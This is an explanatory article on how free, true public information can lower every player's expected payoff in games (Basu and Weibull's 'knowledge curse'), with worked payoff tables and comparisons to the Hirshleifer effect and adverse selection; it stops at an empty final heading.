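# How new knowledge can lead rational agents into a prisoner's dilemma

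## Games, rational choice and what it means to know something

In decision theory, the value of information is a person's expected payoff with the information minus their expected payoff without it. For someone who acts alone and learns for free, that value is never negative, since a person can always ignore a useless fact. But in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose, the value can be negative for everyone at once. In *A knowledge curse*, the economists Basu and Weibull (2024) use that name for cases in which free and true knowledge about the world lowers everyone's expected payoff, even though each person uses it rationally.

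### Payoff tables, dominant actions and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants that outcome. It can reflect money, but also sympathy, guilt or fatigue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a small example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one, and either cap rather than none. Each must decide whether to give the cap away or keep it, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each player values their own cap at 2 and the other cap at 3. The table puts Bill's payoff first in each cell.

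| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bill keeps** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Rose gives her cap, Bill gets 3 by giving his and 5 by keeping it. If Rose keeps hers, he gets 0 by giving and 2 by keeping. Keeping is therefore his dominant action, meaning that he gets more from it than from any alternative, whatever the others do. Rose is in the same position, so both keep their caps and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each by swapping.

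An action's own effect is what it does to the payoff of the player who takes it, and its external effect is what it does to everyone else's. Giving the cap away has an own effect of −2 and an external effect of +3, but Bill and Rose each consider only the own effect.

A game is a prisoner's dilemma when its four payoffs satisfy *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, as they do here with 5 > 3 > 2 > 0. The payoffs are the temptation *T* for keeping while the other gives, the reward *R* when both give, the punishment *P* when both keep, and the sucker's payoff *S* for giving while the other keeps. Keeping is dominant because *T* > *R* and *P* > *S*, but both players do worse when both keep than when both give, because *R* > *P*. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had already studied the structure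 in 1950, when they persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row.

Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people would arrive at what is now called a Nash equilibrium. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what that player believes the others will do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to what the others actually do, so nobody gains by switching alone. In the cap game, the only equilibrium is for both players to keep.

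Many games have no dominant action. In the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now the reward exceeds the temptation, and the game has two equilibria, one where each hunter gets 4 and one where each gets 3. A hunter who is sure the other will go for the stag does the same. A hunter with doubts goes for the stag only if the chance that the other will too is above three quarters, because 4 times that chance has to exceed the guaranteed 3 from chasing hares. If each hunter expects the other to chase hares, both will chase hares, and neither has a reason to switch. This is a coordination trap, a bad outcome that persists because each player expects the others to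 stick to it, even though a better stable outcome exists.

A believable promise is enough to get the hunters to hunt the stag, but it wouldn't change Bill's choice, because he would keep his cap even if he were certain that Rose would hand over hers. Some critics, including Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, conclude that the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of cooperation that is difficult but possible, and the stag hunt may fit such cases better.

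### States of nature

Payoffs often depend on some fact that no player controls, such as how dangerous a virus is or whether a hill contains ore. Game theorists call this fact the state of nature. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study an investment game of this type. In a version with round numbers, Ada and Ben each decide whether to invest in a mine. If both invest, each gains 14 when the ore is rich and loses 6 when it is poor. A player who invests alone gets 10 less in either case, and a player who stays out gets nothing.

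Before any survey of the hill, Ada and Ben think rich and poor ore equally likely. These starting probabilities are their priors. The expected payoff of an outcome is the sum of its payoffs in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. For joint investment it is ½ × 14 + ½ × (−6) = 4. The same sum for every combination of actions gives the game that Ada and Ben face while neither knows the state, with Ada's payoff first:

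| | Rich ore | Poor ore | State unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 14, 14 | −6, −6 | 4, 4 |
| Only Ada invests | 4, 0 | −16, 0 | −6, 0 |
| Only Ben invests | 0, 4 | 0, −16 | 0, −6 |
| Neither invests | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(Averages like these need payoffs that measure how much better one outcome is than another. For the ordering that defines a prisoner's dilemma, a ranking is enough.)

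The averaged game can be of a different kind from the games that went into it. Investing is dominant when the ore is rich, and staying out is dominant when it is poor. When the players don't know which it is, neither action is dominant. The game is then a stag hunt, shown in the last column, in which investing is the better choice only if the other player is more than 60 per cent likely to invest too. If both players read a reliable survey, they play one of the other two games instead.

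### What a discovery can be about

A survey changes what the players know about the state but not their possible actions, while other discoveries add an action. Suppose Bill and Rose trade by exchanging closed boxes, and at first neither thinks of handing over an empty one. They swap and get 3 each. Once both have thought of the empty box, they are in the prisoner's dilemma and get 2 each. Basu and Weibull cite the first nuclear test, in 1945, as a discovery that added an action. They don't find the harm it can do paradoxical, because a new action makes a new game. They do consider it surprising that harm can follow when the possible actions stay the same and people merely understand the state better.

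A player can also learn something about the other players. Suppose that ending up with both caps would embarrass Rose, so that this outcome is worth only 1 to her. She now does best to give if Bill gives and to keep if Bill keeps. If she assumes Bill is like her, she gives her cap away and is left with nothing. If she learns Bill's payoffs and that he acts on them, she keeps her cap, and both get 2. Her choice changes even though the payoffs and available actions stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a game like this a "common knowledge PD". Rose has to know Bill's payoffs as well as her own to see that keeping is best, whereas in the original cap game each player needs to know only his or her own.

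### Why free information cannot hurt one person

In the mine example, if Ben will invest whatever happens, Ada faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty. Without a survey, her best choice is to invest, for an expected payoff of 4. With a free and perfectly accurate survey, she invests when the ore is rich and stays out when it is poor, for an expected payoff of ½ × 14 + ½ × 0 = 7, so the survey is worth 7 − 4 = 3 to her.

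The general proof takes a few lines. Write *p*(*s*) for the probability of state *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of action *a* in that state. Someone who must choose without knowing the state picks the single action with the best average, and gets

max*ₐ* Σ*ₛ* *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

Someone who learns the state first picks the best action for each state, and can expect

Σ*ₛ* *p*(*s*) max*ₐ* *u*(*a*, *s*).

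Let *a*\* be the best action for the uninformed chooser. In each state, the payoff from *a*\* is at most the payoff from the best action for that state. Multiplying both sides by *p*(*s*) and summing over the states shows that the first expression, the maximum of the averages, is no larger than the second, the average of the maxima. The two are equal only when *a*\* is also a best choice in every state with positive probability, in which case the news has no value.

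The same argument covers imperfect information, with possible reports in place of states and the expected payoff after each report in place of *u*. If the survey is right 80 per cent of the time, investing is worth 10 to Ada after a report of rich ore and −2 after a report of poor ore, so she follows the report and expects 5. If the survey is right only 60 per cent of the time, investing is still worth 2 after a report of poor ore, so she invests regardless and again expects 4. The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result, which *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) restates for one player against nature. Adding noise to a signal can never raise the player's expected payoff, and any change to a signal that cannot raise it in any decision problem is equivalent to adding noise.

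The theorem about free information is usually named after I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Leonard Savage had discussed the result in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had proved it even earlier, in a note published only long after his death as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Good assumed that people learn things for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 2022) extends the argument to people who revise their beliefs on uncertain evidence.

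There are objections even in the one-person case. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. A free plot summary would spoil the novel, so the reader rationally declines it. In another of his cases a reliable predictor has filled two boxes, putting $1 in the black one if she foresaw that the chooser would look out of the window to check for rain, and $2 in the white one if she did not. The chooser thinks the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, the chooser takes the white box and can expect $1. Looking would convince the chooser that the predictor foresaw it, and so lead to the black box, which is worth an expected $0.50 as things stand beforehand. (This calculation uses causal decision theory, in which an action counts only for what it brings about.)

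The standard reply, which Wheeler presents as "Bayesian lore" in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, is that learning itself has a hidden downside in all such exceptions. That seems right for the novel, where the summary spoils the suspense, but less plausible for the boxes. Either way, Good's proof requires that *u*(*a*, *s*) be the same number whether or not the person has looked.

### What changes when there are other players

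In a game, that requirement is easy to break. Ada's payoff from investing depends on what Ben does, and the proof worked because Ben was certain to invest. If what Ada learns, or the fact that she learns it, changes Ben's choice, then *u* has different values before and after the survey, and the comparison between the two expressions no longer holds.

So it matters what each player knows about the others. Knowledge is private when only one player has it, mutual when every player has it, and common when every player also knows that everyone has it, knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else does. When one of them says it aloud, the mutual knowledge becomes common.

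That step can change behaviour even though nobody learns a new fact about anything outside the room. Suppose two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both know that at least one face is dirty. The cook announces this and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone with a dirty face has wiped it. At the first ring nobody moves. Each diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped their face at the first ring. At the second ring both wipe their faces. Without the announcement neither could have made this inference, because neither knew that the other knew at least one face was dirty.

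At the mine, suppose that Ada and Ben start out both investing, and compare their expected payoffs under an accurate survey according to who reads it:

| Who knows the state | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 4 |
| Ada, in secret | 7 | −1 |
| Ada, and Ben knows that she knows | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 7 |

The third row departs from the one-person theorem. Ben realises that Ada will now invest only when the ore is rich. If he keeps investing without knowing the state, he gains 14 when she invests and loses 16 when she doesn't, an average of −1, so he pulls out. Ada still invests when the ore is rich, but she now does so alone and earns 4 half the time. A free and accurate survey has cut her expected payoff from 4 to 2 and Ben's from 4 to 0. In the last row, both players have a dominant action in each state, so it makes no difference whether their knowledge is common or merely mutual.

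Theorists disagree about how to describe the third row. In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) objects that the familiar examples of harmful information compare equilibria of two different games. He argues for placing both situations inside one larger game, and he proves that if only one player's information improves in that game, that player cannot be worse off at equilibrium. This is the case in the second row, where Ben's information stays the same and Ada gains. In the third row, Ben also learns that Ada has read the survey. Neyman's theorem therefore implies that the harm to Ada comes from Ben's reaction, but it gives her no way to prevent that reaction once he has found out.

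A player can also know the state without knowing what the other player will do. In Awaya and Krishna's opening example, investing pays *θ* to each player if both invest and *θ* − 1 to a player who invests alone, and *θ* is −1, 0.75 or 2 with equal probability. (Any middle value between ½ and 1 would work.) One player knows *θ* exactly. The other gets a crude signal, which is bad at −1, good at 2 and equally likely to be either at 0.75, and does best to invest only when the signal is good. The players earn the same as each other when *θ* is −1 or 2. When *θ* is 0.75, the well-informed player invests without knowing which signal the other received and averages 0.25, while the other invests only when certain that both will invest and averages 0.375. The better-informed player therefore earns less on average. Awaya and Krishna point out that comparing the two players is separate from asking whether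 more information would help or harm either one.

In some games, more information is guaranteed to leave no player worse off. In *Positive Value of Information in Games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2002) consider games in which, once the players have their information, one pair of expected payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other they could reach. They prove that this pair is then an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with less detailed information gives any player more. The mine game meets the condition when Ada and Ben both read the survey, because nothing they could do would give either of them more than 7. The cap game does not meet it, because Bill's favourite outcome, owning both caps, is the worst one for Rose. If a discovery about the state of nature puts players into a game like Bill and Rose's, the guarantee does not apply.

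## The Basu–Weibull example and the condition behind it

Basu drew the example on a blackboard in his Cornell office in 2023 while discussing game theory with Weibull, according to Fleischman's *The 'knowledge curse'* (2024). It starts from what Basu and Weibull call the Base Game. Two people, or many people who meet in random pairs, each choose between actions A and B. The first player's payoff comes first in each cell.

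| Base Game | Second plays A | Second plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 53, 53 | 51, 52 |
| **First plays B** | 52, 51 | 50, 50 |

Whatever the other player does, choosing A gives a payoff 1 higher than choosing B, so A is dominant. Both players choose A and get 53 each, the highest payoff in the table. These numbers are expected payoffs. Actual payoffs vary from one occasion to the next, but the players don't know when or why, so they can't adjust their choices to the variation.

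### A discovery that adds an action

Suppose first that a scientific advance gives both players a third action, C.

| Expanded game | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 53, 53 | 51, 52 | 0, 55 |
| **First plays B** | 52, 51 | 50, 50 | 0, 54 |
| **First plays C** | 55, 0 | 54, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 2 more from C than from A if the other player chooses A, 3 more if the other chooses B, and 1 more if the other chooses C, so C is the new dominant action. Its external effect is much larger, since anyone whose opponent plays C gets at most 1. Both players choose C and get 1 each, instead of the 53 they got before. Without B, which nobody plays, the payoffs are 55 > 53 > 1 > 0, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

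A person acting alone cannot lose by gaining an option, because they can ignore it. Here both players would prefer that neither use C, but neither has a reason to avoid using it. Basu and Weibull quote the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's recollection of the first nuclear test: "We knew the world would not be the same."

Whether a discovery counts as a new action or as new knowledge can depend on how finely the modeller describes the actions. Suppose people have always been able to mix a hundred different powders, one of which works like C, and the other ninety-nine give their user a payoff of zero. When nobody knows which one works, a powder picked at random has an average payoff of 0.55 against someone playing A, so nobody uses one. A chemist who then identifies the right powder doesn't expand what anyone can physically do. People only learn a fact about the state of nature, but their payoffs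 fall from 53 to 1, which meets the definition of a knowledge curse.

### A discovery that adds only knowledge

In Basu and Weibull's main example, the players choose between A and B throughout. A new Galileo discovers that payoffs depend on the moon's phase, which is phase 1 half the time and phase 2 the other half.

| Phase 1 | Second plays A | Second plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 4, 4 | 101, 1 |
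| **First plays B** | 1, 101 | 98, 98 |

| Phase 2 | Second plays A | Second plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 102, 102 | 1, 103 |
| **First plays B** | 103, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each cell of the Base Game is the average of the matching cells in phases 1 and 2. For example, when both play A, they get 4 in phase 1 and 102 in phase 2, which average 53.

In phase 1, A is dominant, and each player gets 4 if both choose A but would get 98 if both chose B. In phase 2, B is dominant, and each gets 2 if both choose B but would get 102 if both chose A. Both phases are prisoner's dilemmas, with the roles of A and B reversed. Players who know the phase choose A in phase 1 and B in phase 2, so they get 4 or 2 with equal probability. Their expected payoff is 3, down from 53 when they don't know the phase.

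All of the loss comes from phase 2. In phase 1 the players choose A and get 4 whether or not they know the phase. In phase 2 uninformed players choose A and get 102, while informed players choose B and get 2. Informed players therefore get 100 less half of the time, or 50 less on average.

If the players knew the phase and could make a binding agreement, they would do better than they do in ignorance. They would both play B in phase 1 and A in phase 2, and average 100 each, which is 47 more than they get without Galileo's discovery.

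### Why the average looks harmless

Splitting each payoff into own and external effects makes the reason easier to see. Basu and Weibull don't do this, but the figures follow from their tables by subtraction. Each figure is the effect of playing A instead of B, which in these tables is the same whatever the other player does.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own effect of A | +3 | −1 | +1 |
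| External effect of A | −97 | +101 | +2 |

On average, then, A benefits both the person who plays it and the other player. Someone who doesn't know the phase plays A for the +1, and the other player also gets the external effect. In phase 2 that effect is worth 101. A player who recognises phase 2 switches to B to save 1, and the other player loses 101. Since both switch, each ends up 100 worse off.

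The large external effects nearly cancel in the average, so the Base Game doesn't show how large they are. If they were +4 and 0, with the own effects unchanged, the Base Game would be the same because the average would be the same, but informed players would earn 53.5, slightly more than ignorant ones. The Base Game would also be the same with −997 and +1,001, but informed players would earn −447. Someone who knows only the average payoffs therefore cannot tell whether a discovery will help players, hurt them a little or hurt them badly.

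### The condition for two states

Basu and Weibull generalise the example to any symmetric game with two actions, A and B, and two states, which have probabilities *λ* and 1 − *λ*. The payoff in state 1 from playing A against B is *u*₁(A, B), and the other payoffs follow the same notation. They assume that A is dominant in state 1 and also on average, and that B is dominant in state 2.

Players who don't know the state both choose A, and each can expect

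*λu*₁(A, A) + (1 − *λ*)*u*₂(A, A).

Players who know it choose A in state 1 and B in state 2, and can expect

*λu*₁(A, A) + (1 − *λ*)*u*₂(B, B).

The value of information is the second expression minus the first:

(1 − *λ*)[*u*₂(B, B) − *u*₂(A, A)].

It is negative, meaning there is a knowledge curse, exactly when *u*₂(A, A) > *u*₂(B, B). This condition holds when players get a higher payoff if both choose A than if both choose B, in the state where informed players switch to B. In the moon example, the formula gives ½ × (2 − 102) = −50.

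This condition turns state 2 into a prisoner's dilemma. Because B is dominant there, *u*₂(B, A) > *u*₂(A, A) and *u*₂(B, B) > *u*₂(A, B). Putting the condition between these two inequalities gives

*u*₂(B, A) > *u*₂(A, A) > *u*₂(B, B) > *u*₂(A, B),

which is the ordering *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. When B is dominant, the four payoffs can rank in six different ways, ignoring ties, and only this one produces a curse. In the other five, joint B pays more than joint A, so the informed players gain by switching.

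State 1 need not be a dilemma. Suppose two neighbouring farmers must decide whether to spray against an unidentified pest. If it is a beetle, it stays in the field where it lands, and a farmer who sprays gains 3. If it is a moth, it spreads, and a farmer who sprays loses a net 1 but saves the neighbour 2. The two pests are equally likely.

| | Beetle | Moth | Pest unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both spray | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
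| Only the first sprays | 3, 0 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Only the second sprays | 0, 3 | 2, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Neither sprays | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

While the pest is unknown, spraying is dominant and each farmer expects a payoff of 2. Once a laboratory can tell the two pests apart, both farmers still spray against the beetle, but neither sprays against the moth. Each now expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. Farmers who can't tell which pest they have spray because it might be the beetle, and this also protects them when it is the moth.

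### Any finite game

The same comparison works for any finite number of players, actions and states. Let *a* now stand for a list with one action for each player, and let *uᵢ*(*a*, *s*) be player *i*'s payoff from that list in state *s*. Suppose the players choose the list *a*\* when they don't know the state, and the list *â*(*s*) when they know that the state is *s*. There is a knowledge curse if

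Σ*ₛ* *p*(*s*) *uᵢ*(*â*(*s*), *s*) < Σ*ₛ* *p*(*s*) *uᵢ*(*a*\*, *s*) for every player *i*.

Good's theorem rules this out for a single person, who makes the best available choice in each state. With several players, *â*(*s*) is only the list they settle on when each responds to the others, and another list may be better for all of them.

Basu and Weibull leave open how the analyst arrives at *a*\* and *â*(*s*). They call each a "solution", meaning a prediction of play, which may rest on dominant actions, a unique Nash equilibrium or some other standard that suits the case. All they require is one solution for the average game and one for each state.

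### A curse without a prisoner's dilemma

Their second example is the Hawk–Dove game, also known as Chicken. Two players contest a prize worth 1, and each can fight or yield. If only one fights, that player takes the prize. If both yield, each can expect half of it. If both fight, each is equally likely to win, and the loser incurs a loss of *c*, which is 2 or 4 with equal probability.

Neither action is dominant, because fighting is the best response to someone who yields and yielding is the best response to someone who fights. The game is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma at either cost. Basu and Weibull take its only evolutionarily stable strategy as the solution. Once everyone else has adopted such a strategy, no small group can do better than them by playing differently. In this game, the strategy is to fight with probability 1/*c*. When everyone does this, fighting and yielding both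 have an expected payoff of ½(1 − 1/*c*).

| | Chance that a player fights | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cost known to be 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Cost known to be 4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Cost unknown, average 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Players who know the cost can expect 5/16, the average of 1/4 and 3/8. This is 1/48, or about 6 per cent, less than the 1/3 they could expect without knowing it.

The loss comes from how often both players fight at each cost. Ignorant players both fight one time in nine at either cost. Informed players both fight one time in four when the cost is 2, and one time in sixteen when it is 4. Having fewer fights when the cost is 4 raises their payoff in that state from 5/18 to 3/8. But they have many more fights when the cost is 2, and their payoff there drops from 7/18 to 1/4, which is more than they gain in the other state.

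The payoff ½(1 − 1/*c*) is a concave function of the cost, which means it rises with *c* but ever more slowly. By Jensen's inequality, the average of such a function at two points is below its value at the average point. Informed players get the average of the payoffs at the two costs, so they do worse on average than ignorant players, who get the payoff at the average cost. For one person choosing among actions whose payoffs are linear in *c*, the best available payoff is convex instead, because it is the highest of several straight lines.

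In games the curve can be concave or convex. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002), in *The Value of Public Information in a Cournot Duopoly*, study two firms that have the same costs and information and choose output simultaneously. They prove that, in a broad class of such markets, better public information cannot raise the firms' expected profits if equilibrium profit is concave in the unknown demand and cost, and cannot lower them if it is convex.

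In a simple convex case, the price is 10 minus total output, and the cost of making one unit is 2 or 6 with equal probability. Each firm's equilibrium profit is (10 − cost)²/9. Firms that don't know the cost treat it as 4 and expect a profit of 4 each, while firms that know it expect about 4.44 each. The uncertainty about costs resembles that in the Hawk–Dove game, but here both players gain from resolving it.

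### How much rests on the assumptions

In each of their games, Basu and Weibull compare one predicted outcome before the discovery with one after it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* and Einy and colleagues both warn that this comparison loses its meaning when a game has several equilibria, because the conclusion may depend on which ones the analyst picks. The Hawk–Dove result is vulnerable to this because the game also has two equilibria in which one player always fights and the other always yields. Two people might adopt one of these by, for example, following a rule that whoever arrived first fights. The fighter then gets 1 and the other gets 0 at either cost, so learning the cost changes nothing.

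Knowledge can hurt players even when the game they play without it has several equilibria. *Sending Information to Interactive Receivers Playing a Generalized Prisoners' Dilemma* (Eliaz and Serrano, 2010) gives an example with three actions and three equally likely states. Each state is a prisoner's dilemma with a different dominant action, and players who know the state get 0. Players who don't know it face the average of the three payoff tables, in which they get 4/3 each if they choose the same action and 1 each if they choose different ones. Every outcome of this averaged game pays more than 0, so uninformed players do better than informed ones whichever equilibrium they reach, and even if they reach none.

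The symmetry assumption matters more, because it makes all players lose together. Suppose that in phase 2 of the moon example, the first player's choice of A gave the second player only 0.5 instead of 101. When both switch to B, the second player gains 1 from their own switch and loses 0.5 from the first player's. Knowing the phase now raises the second player's expected payoff by 0.25, while the first player still loses 50. The inequality no longer holds for every player, although the total payoff has collapsed. Basu and Weibull offer that inequality as a definition of the knowledge curse, but they also describe the curse as a fall in society's expected welfare. The two are equivalent in their symmetric games, but one can hold without the other when players differ.

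Other papers show different patterns of harm in games between unlike players. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which information helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who does not, or nobody. They exempt only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and only when the players share the same beliefs. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025), public information can harm one member of a network, or the network as a whole, depending on who cares about whose actions.

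The players must also know the odds of each state without knowing which state they are in. Basu and Weibull find this plausible because people in an epidemic may know how common and how dangerous each strain is without knowing which one is going around. The moon example hardly needs the assumption. A's own effect averages 3*λ* − (1 − *λ*), which is positive when *λ* is above one quarter. Below that, ignorant players choose B, and learning the phase makes them switch in phase 1, where their payoff falls from 98 to 4. Because both phases are dilemmas, knowledge makes the players worse off whatever the odds. Ignorant players who misjudged the odds and settled on B would still average 50.

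The result in the farmers' case is less robust because it depends on the beetle's probability. If that probability is below one quarter, farmers who can't identify the pest don't spray and get 0. In that case, the laboratory leads them to spray against the beetle, and both gain.

Players can also have partial knowledge of the state. Suppose both players in the moon example see a forecast of the phase, and the two phases are equally likely. If the forecast is right less than 75 per cent of the time, it does no harm, because A's own effect stays positive after either report and both players ignore the forecast. Above 75 per cent they follow it, and their expected payoff drops from 53 to about 27. The payoff is 22.4 at 80 per cent accuracy and falls to 3 as the forecast becomes perfect. Early progress on such a question could therefore look harmless until it changes behaviour.

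Selfishness matters more than any of these. Suppose the payoffs in the tables are sums of money, and each player values the other's money at a fraction *w* of their own. In phase 2, A has an own effect of −1, but its effect on the other player is worth 101*w* to the person who plays it. Players stay with A if *w* is above 1/101, about 1 per cent, and the curse disappears. If *w* is above 3/97, about 3 per cent, they also switch to B in phase 1, and the informed players earn the full 100. Basu and Weibull make the general point that knowledge is always beneficial among people with a strong enough moral motivation, and in their own example very little is enough.

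The same goes for their assumption that each pair plays only once. If a pair plays many rounds without ever knowing the phase, each player can guarantee an average of 51, and the two cannot both average more than 53. Basu and Weibull note that much more becomes possible if the players know the phase in every round. They can still get 4 in phase 1 and 2 in phase 2, but patient players can also sustain 98 and 102 by making future cooperation depend on past behaviour.

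The players need little patience to sustain cooperation. Suppose each player cooperates until someone fails to, then plays the dominant action forever. A player who breaks the arrangement gains at most 3 now and loses 97 in each later round. If every round is followed by another with probability *δ*, the expected number of later rounds is *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when 97*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is at least 3, which means *δ* must be at least 3 per cent.

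### What the large numbers prove

Basu and Weibull claim only that a knowledge curse can happen. "It is not our claim that this will always happen", they write, adding that the possibility is alarming enough. One consistent example is enough to support that claim, and theirs is consistent. Its large numbers also show that the harm can be arbitrarily large relative to the private gain that causes it. In phase 2 each player switches to save 1, whether the external effect is 101 or a million.

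The example doesn't show how often discoveries cause such losses, or how large the losses are in practice, since Basu and Weibull chose the 101. *Value of information in noncooperative games* comes closest to a general result. It proves that in all but exceptional games, some small change to the game can give a player more information and a lower payoff. But the theorem allows any detail of the game to change, whereas a scientific discovery reveals the state and leaves the rest of the game unchanged.

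The large numbers in the moon example also make its dilemma easier to escape than a milder one, such as the farmers'. The laboratory lowers the farmers' expected payoffs by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5. Spraying costs a farmer who recognises the moth 1 and gains the neighbour 2, so the farmer will keep spraying only if they value the neighbour's income at more than half their own. If the game is repeated, skipping the spray gains a farmer 1 now and loses 0.5 in each later season, so cooperation requires at least a two-thirds chance of another season with the same neighbour. In the moon example, the corresponding thresholds were 1 per cent and 3 per cent. When the private saving is fixed, a larger external effect increases the loss but reduces the sympathy or patience needed to prevent it. A catastrophic curse of this kind therefore requires players who care almost nothing for each other and hardly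 expect to meet again, though a modest one can occur among fairly decent neighbours.

Modest versions of this result were in the economic literature well before 2024. The payoffs in Eliaz and Serrano's example range only from −1 to 5. Teoh (1997), in *Information Disclosure and Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, had already found that the prospect of more disclosure can lower the expected payoff of everyone contributing to a public good, because they expect to contribute less. Basu and Weibull cite neither work. They say their result differs from earlier ones because public information does harm even when nobody has private information, but Eliaz and Serrano's example also has this feature. It is simpler too, with two actions instead of three, and each player has a dominant action before the players learn anything, so neither has to guess what the other will do.

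## How it differs from other ways in which information does harm

Long before 2024, economists had described several ways true information can lower payoffs. Basu and Weibull list most of them in their introduction and say that the knowledge curse is distinct. Whether they are right depends on who learns what in each older case and why payoffs fall.

### News that arrives before insurance

Suppose a coin toss will leave either Ada or Ben with 100 and the other with 0. Each one's utility is the square root of the money they end up with, so extra money is worth less to them the more they have. If they agree beforehand to split the 100, each gets a utility of √50, or about 7.07. Without an agreement, each has an expected utility of ½√100 + ½√0 = 5, so both would agree to split. But if they see how the coin lands before they can agree, the winner prefers 10 to 7.07 and refuses. Learning the result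 early therefore lowers each one's expected utility from 7.07 to 5, although the total amount of money is still 100.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, illustrated a slightly different point with an economy of identical people whose next harvest will be either 200 or 80 units of corn each. They all own the same things and have no reason to trade, so public news about the harvest changes only prices and has no value to them. But someone who gets the news in secret can sell, at the old prices, claims to corn that will never exist, which raises that person's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. Speculating on the coming price change raises it to 10.88. People therefore have a reason to spend resources on news that doesn't benefit the group. Hirshleifer also found that public news has social value once people can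 use it to decide what to produce.

Information has negative value when people would otherwise have insured each other, as Ada and Ben would. Schlee (2001) proved in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements* that better information makes everyone worse off in competitive markets for sharing risk, provided the economy as a whole trades like a single person who owns all its wealth. In Ada and Ben's case, that imaginary owner would get 100 however the coin lands, so the news wouldn't matter to them. *The value of information in risk-sharing environments with unawareness* gives exceptions in which people haven't thought of everything that might happen, and public information benefits some of them at the expense of others.

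News can also improve decisions. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, call this gain the "Blackwell effect" and weigh it against the Hirshleifer effect. If early news of the toss increased the prize by letting the winner prepare, the prize would have to double to 200 to leave Ada and Ben as well off as with insurance, since ½√200 is also about 7.07.

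The coin toss meets the definition of a knowledge curse, since the news is free, true and public and lowers both expected payoffs. Basu and Weibull nevertheless treat insurance as a separate case, in which a discovery lets insurers identify the people most prone to a risk and refuse to cover them. (For this they credit Hirshleifer, but their reference list gives a 1955 article on compensation for war damage.)

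The two cases differ once the news is out. In each phase of the moon game, another outcome would give both players more. After the toss, changing how the 100 is divided can make Ada or Ben better off only by making the other worse off. The moon players could therefore still avoid the loss by making a binding agreement after the discovery, while Ada and Ben need to make one before the news. Sympathy is also less effective in Ada and Ben's case. The winner of the toss will share only if they value the other's utility at more than 41 per cent of their own, whereas about 1 per cent was enough to prevent the loss in the moon game.

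### When only one side knows

Now suppose Ada secretly learns the result of the toss before they sign. She signs only if she has lost, so she can expect about 8.54 and Ben about 3.54. If Ben finds out that she knows, he will take her willingness to sign as proof that he has won, and refuse. Both can then expect 5 again. Ada would have been better off if she had been unable to learn the result.

In 1970, George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market. Suppose half of used cars are good and half are bad, and buyers and owners always settle on a price halfway between what the car is worth to each. A good car is worth 8 to its owner and 10 to a buyer, while a bad one is worth 2 to its owner and 4 to a buyer.

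| Who can tell good cars from bad | Cars sold | Owner's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All | 1 | 1 |
| Owners only | Bad cars | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Owners and buyers | All | 1 | 1 |

When nobody can tell good cars from bad ones, the average car is worth 5 to its owner and 7 to a buyer, and every car sells for 6. Once owners can tell, the owner of a good car wants at least 8, but a buyer who can't see the difference will pay no more than 7. Owners of good cars stop selling, buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price drops to 3. Economists call this adverse selection. On average, it leaves both buyers and owners worse off, even though the owners have the extra knowledge.

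The remedy is to inform the buyers too. When they can also tell the cars apart, good cars sell for 9, bad ones sell for 3, and the trades that had been lost take place. A knowledge curse can't be remedied this way, because everyone already has the same knowledge.

### Public signals among people who want to match each other

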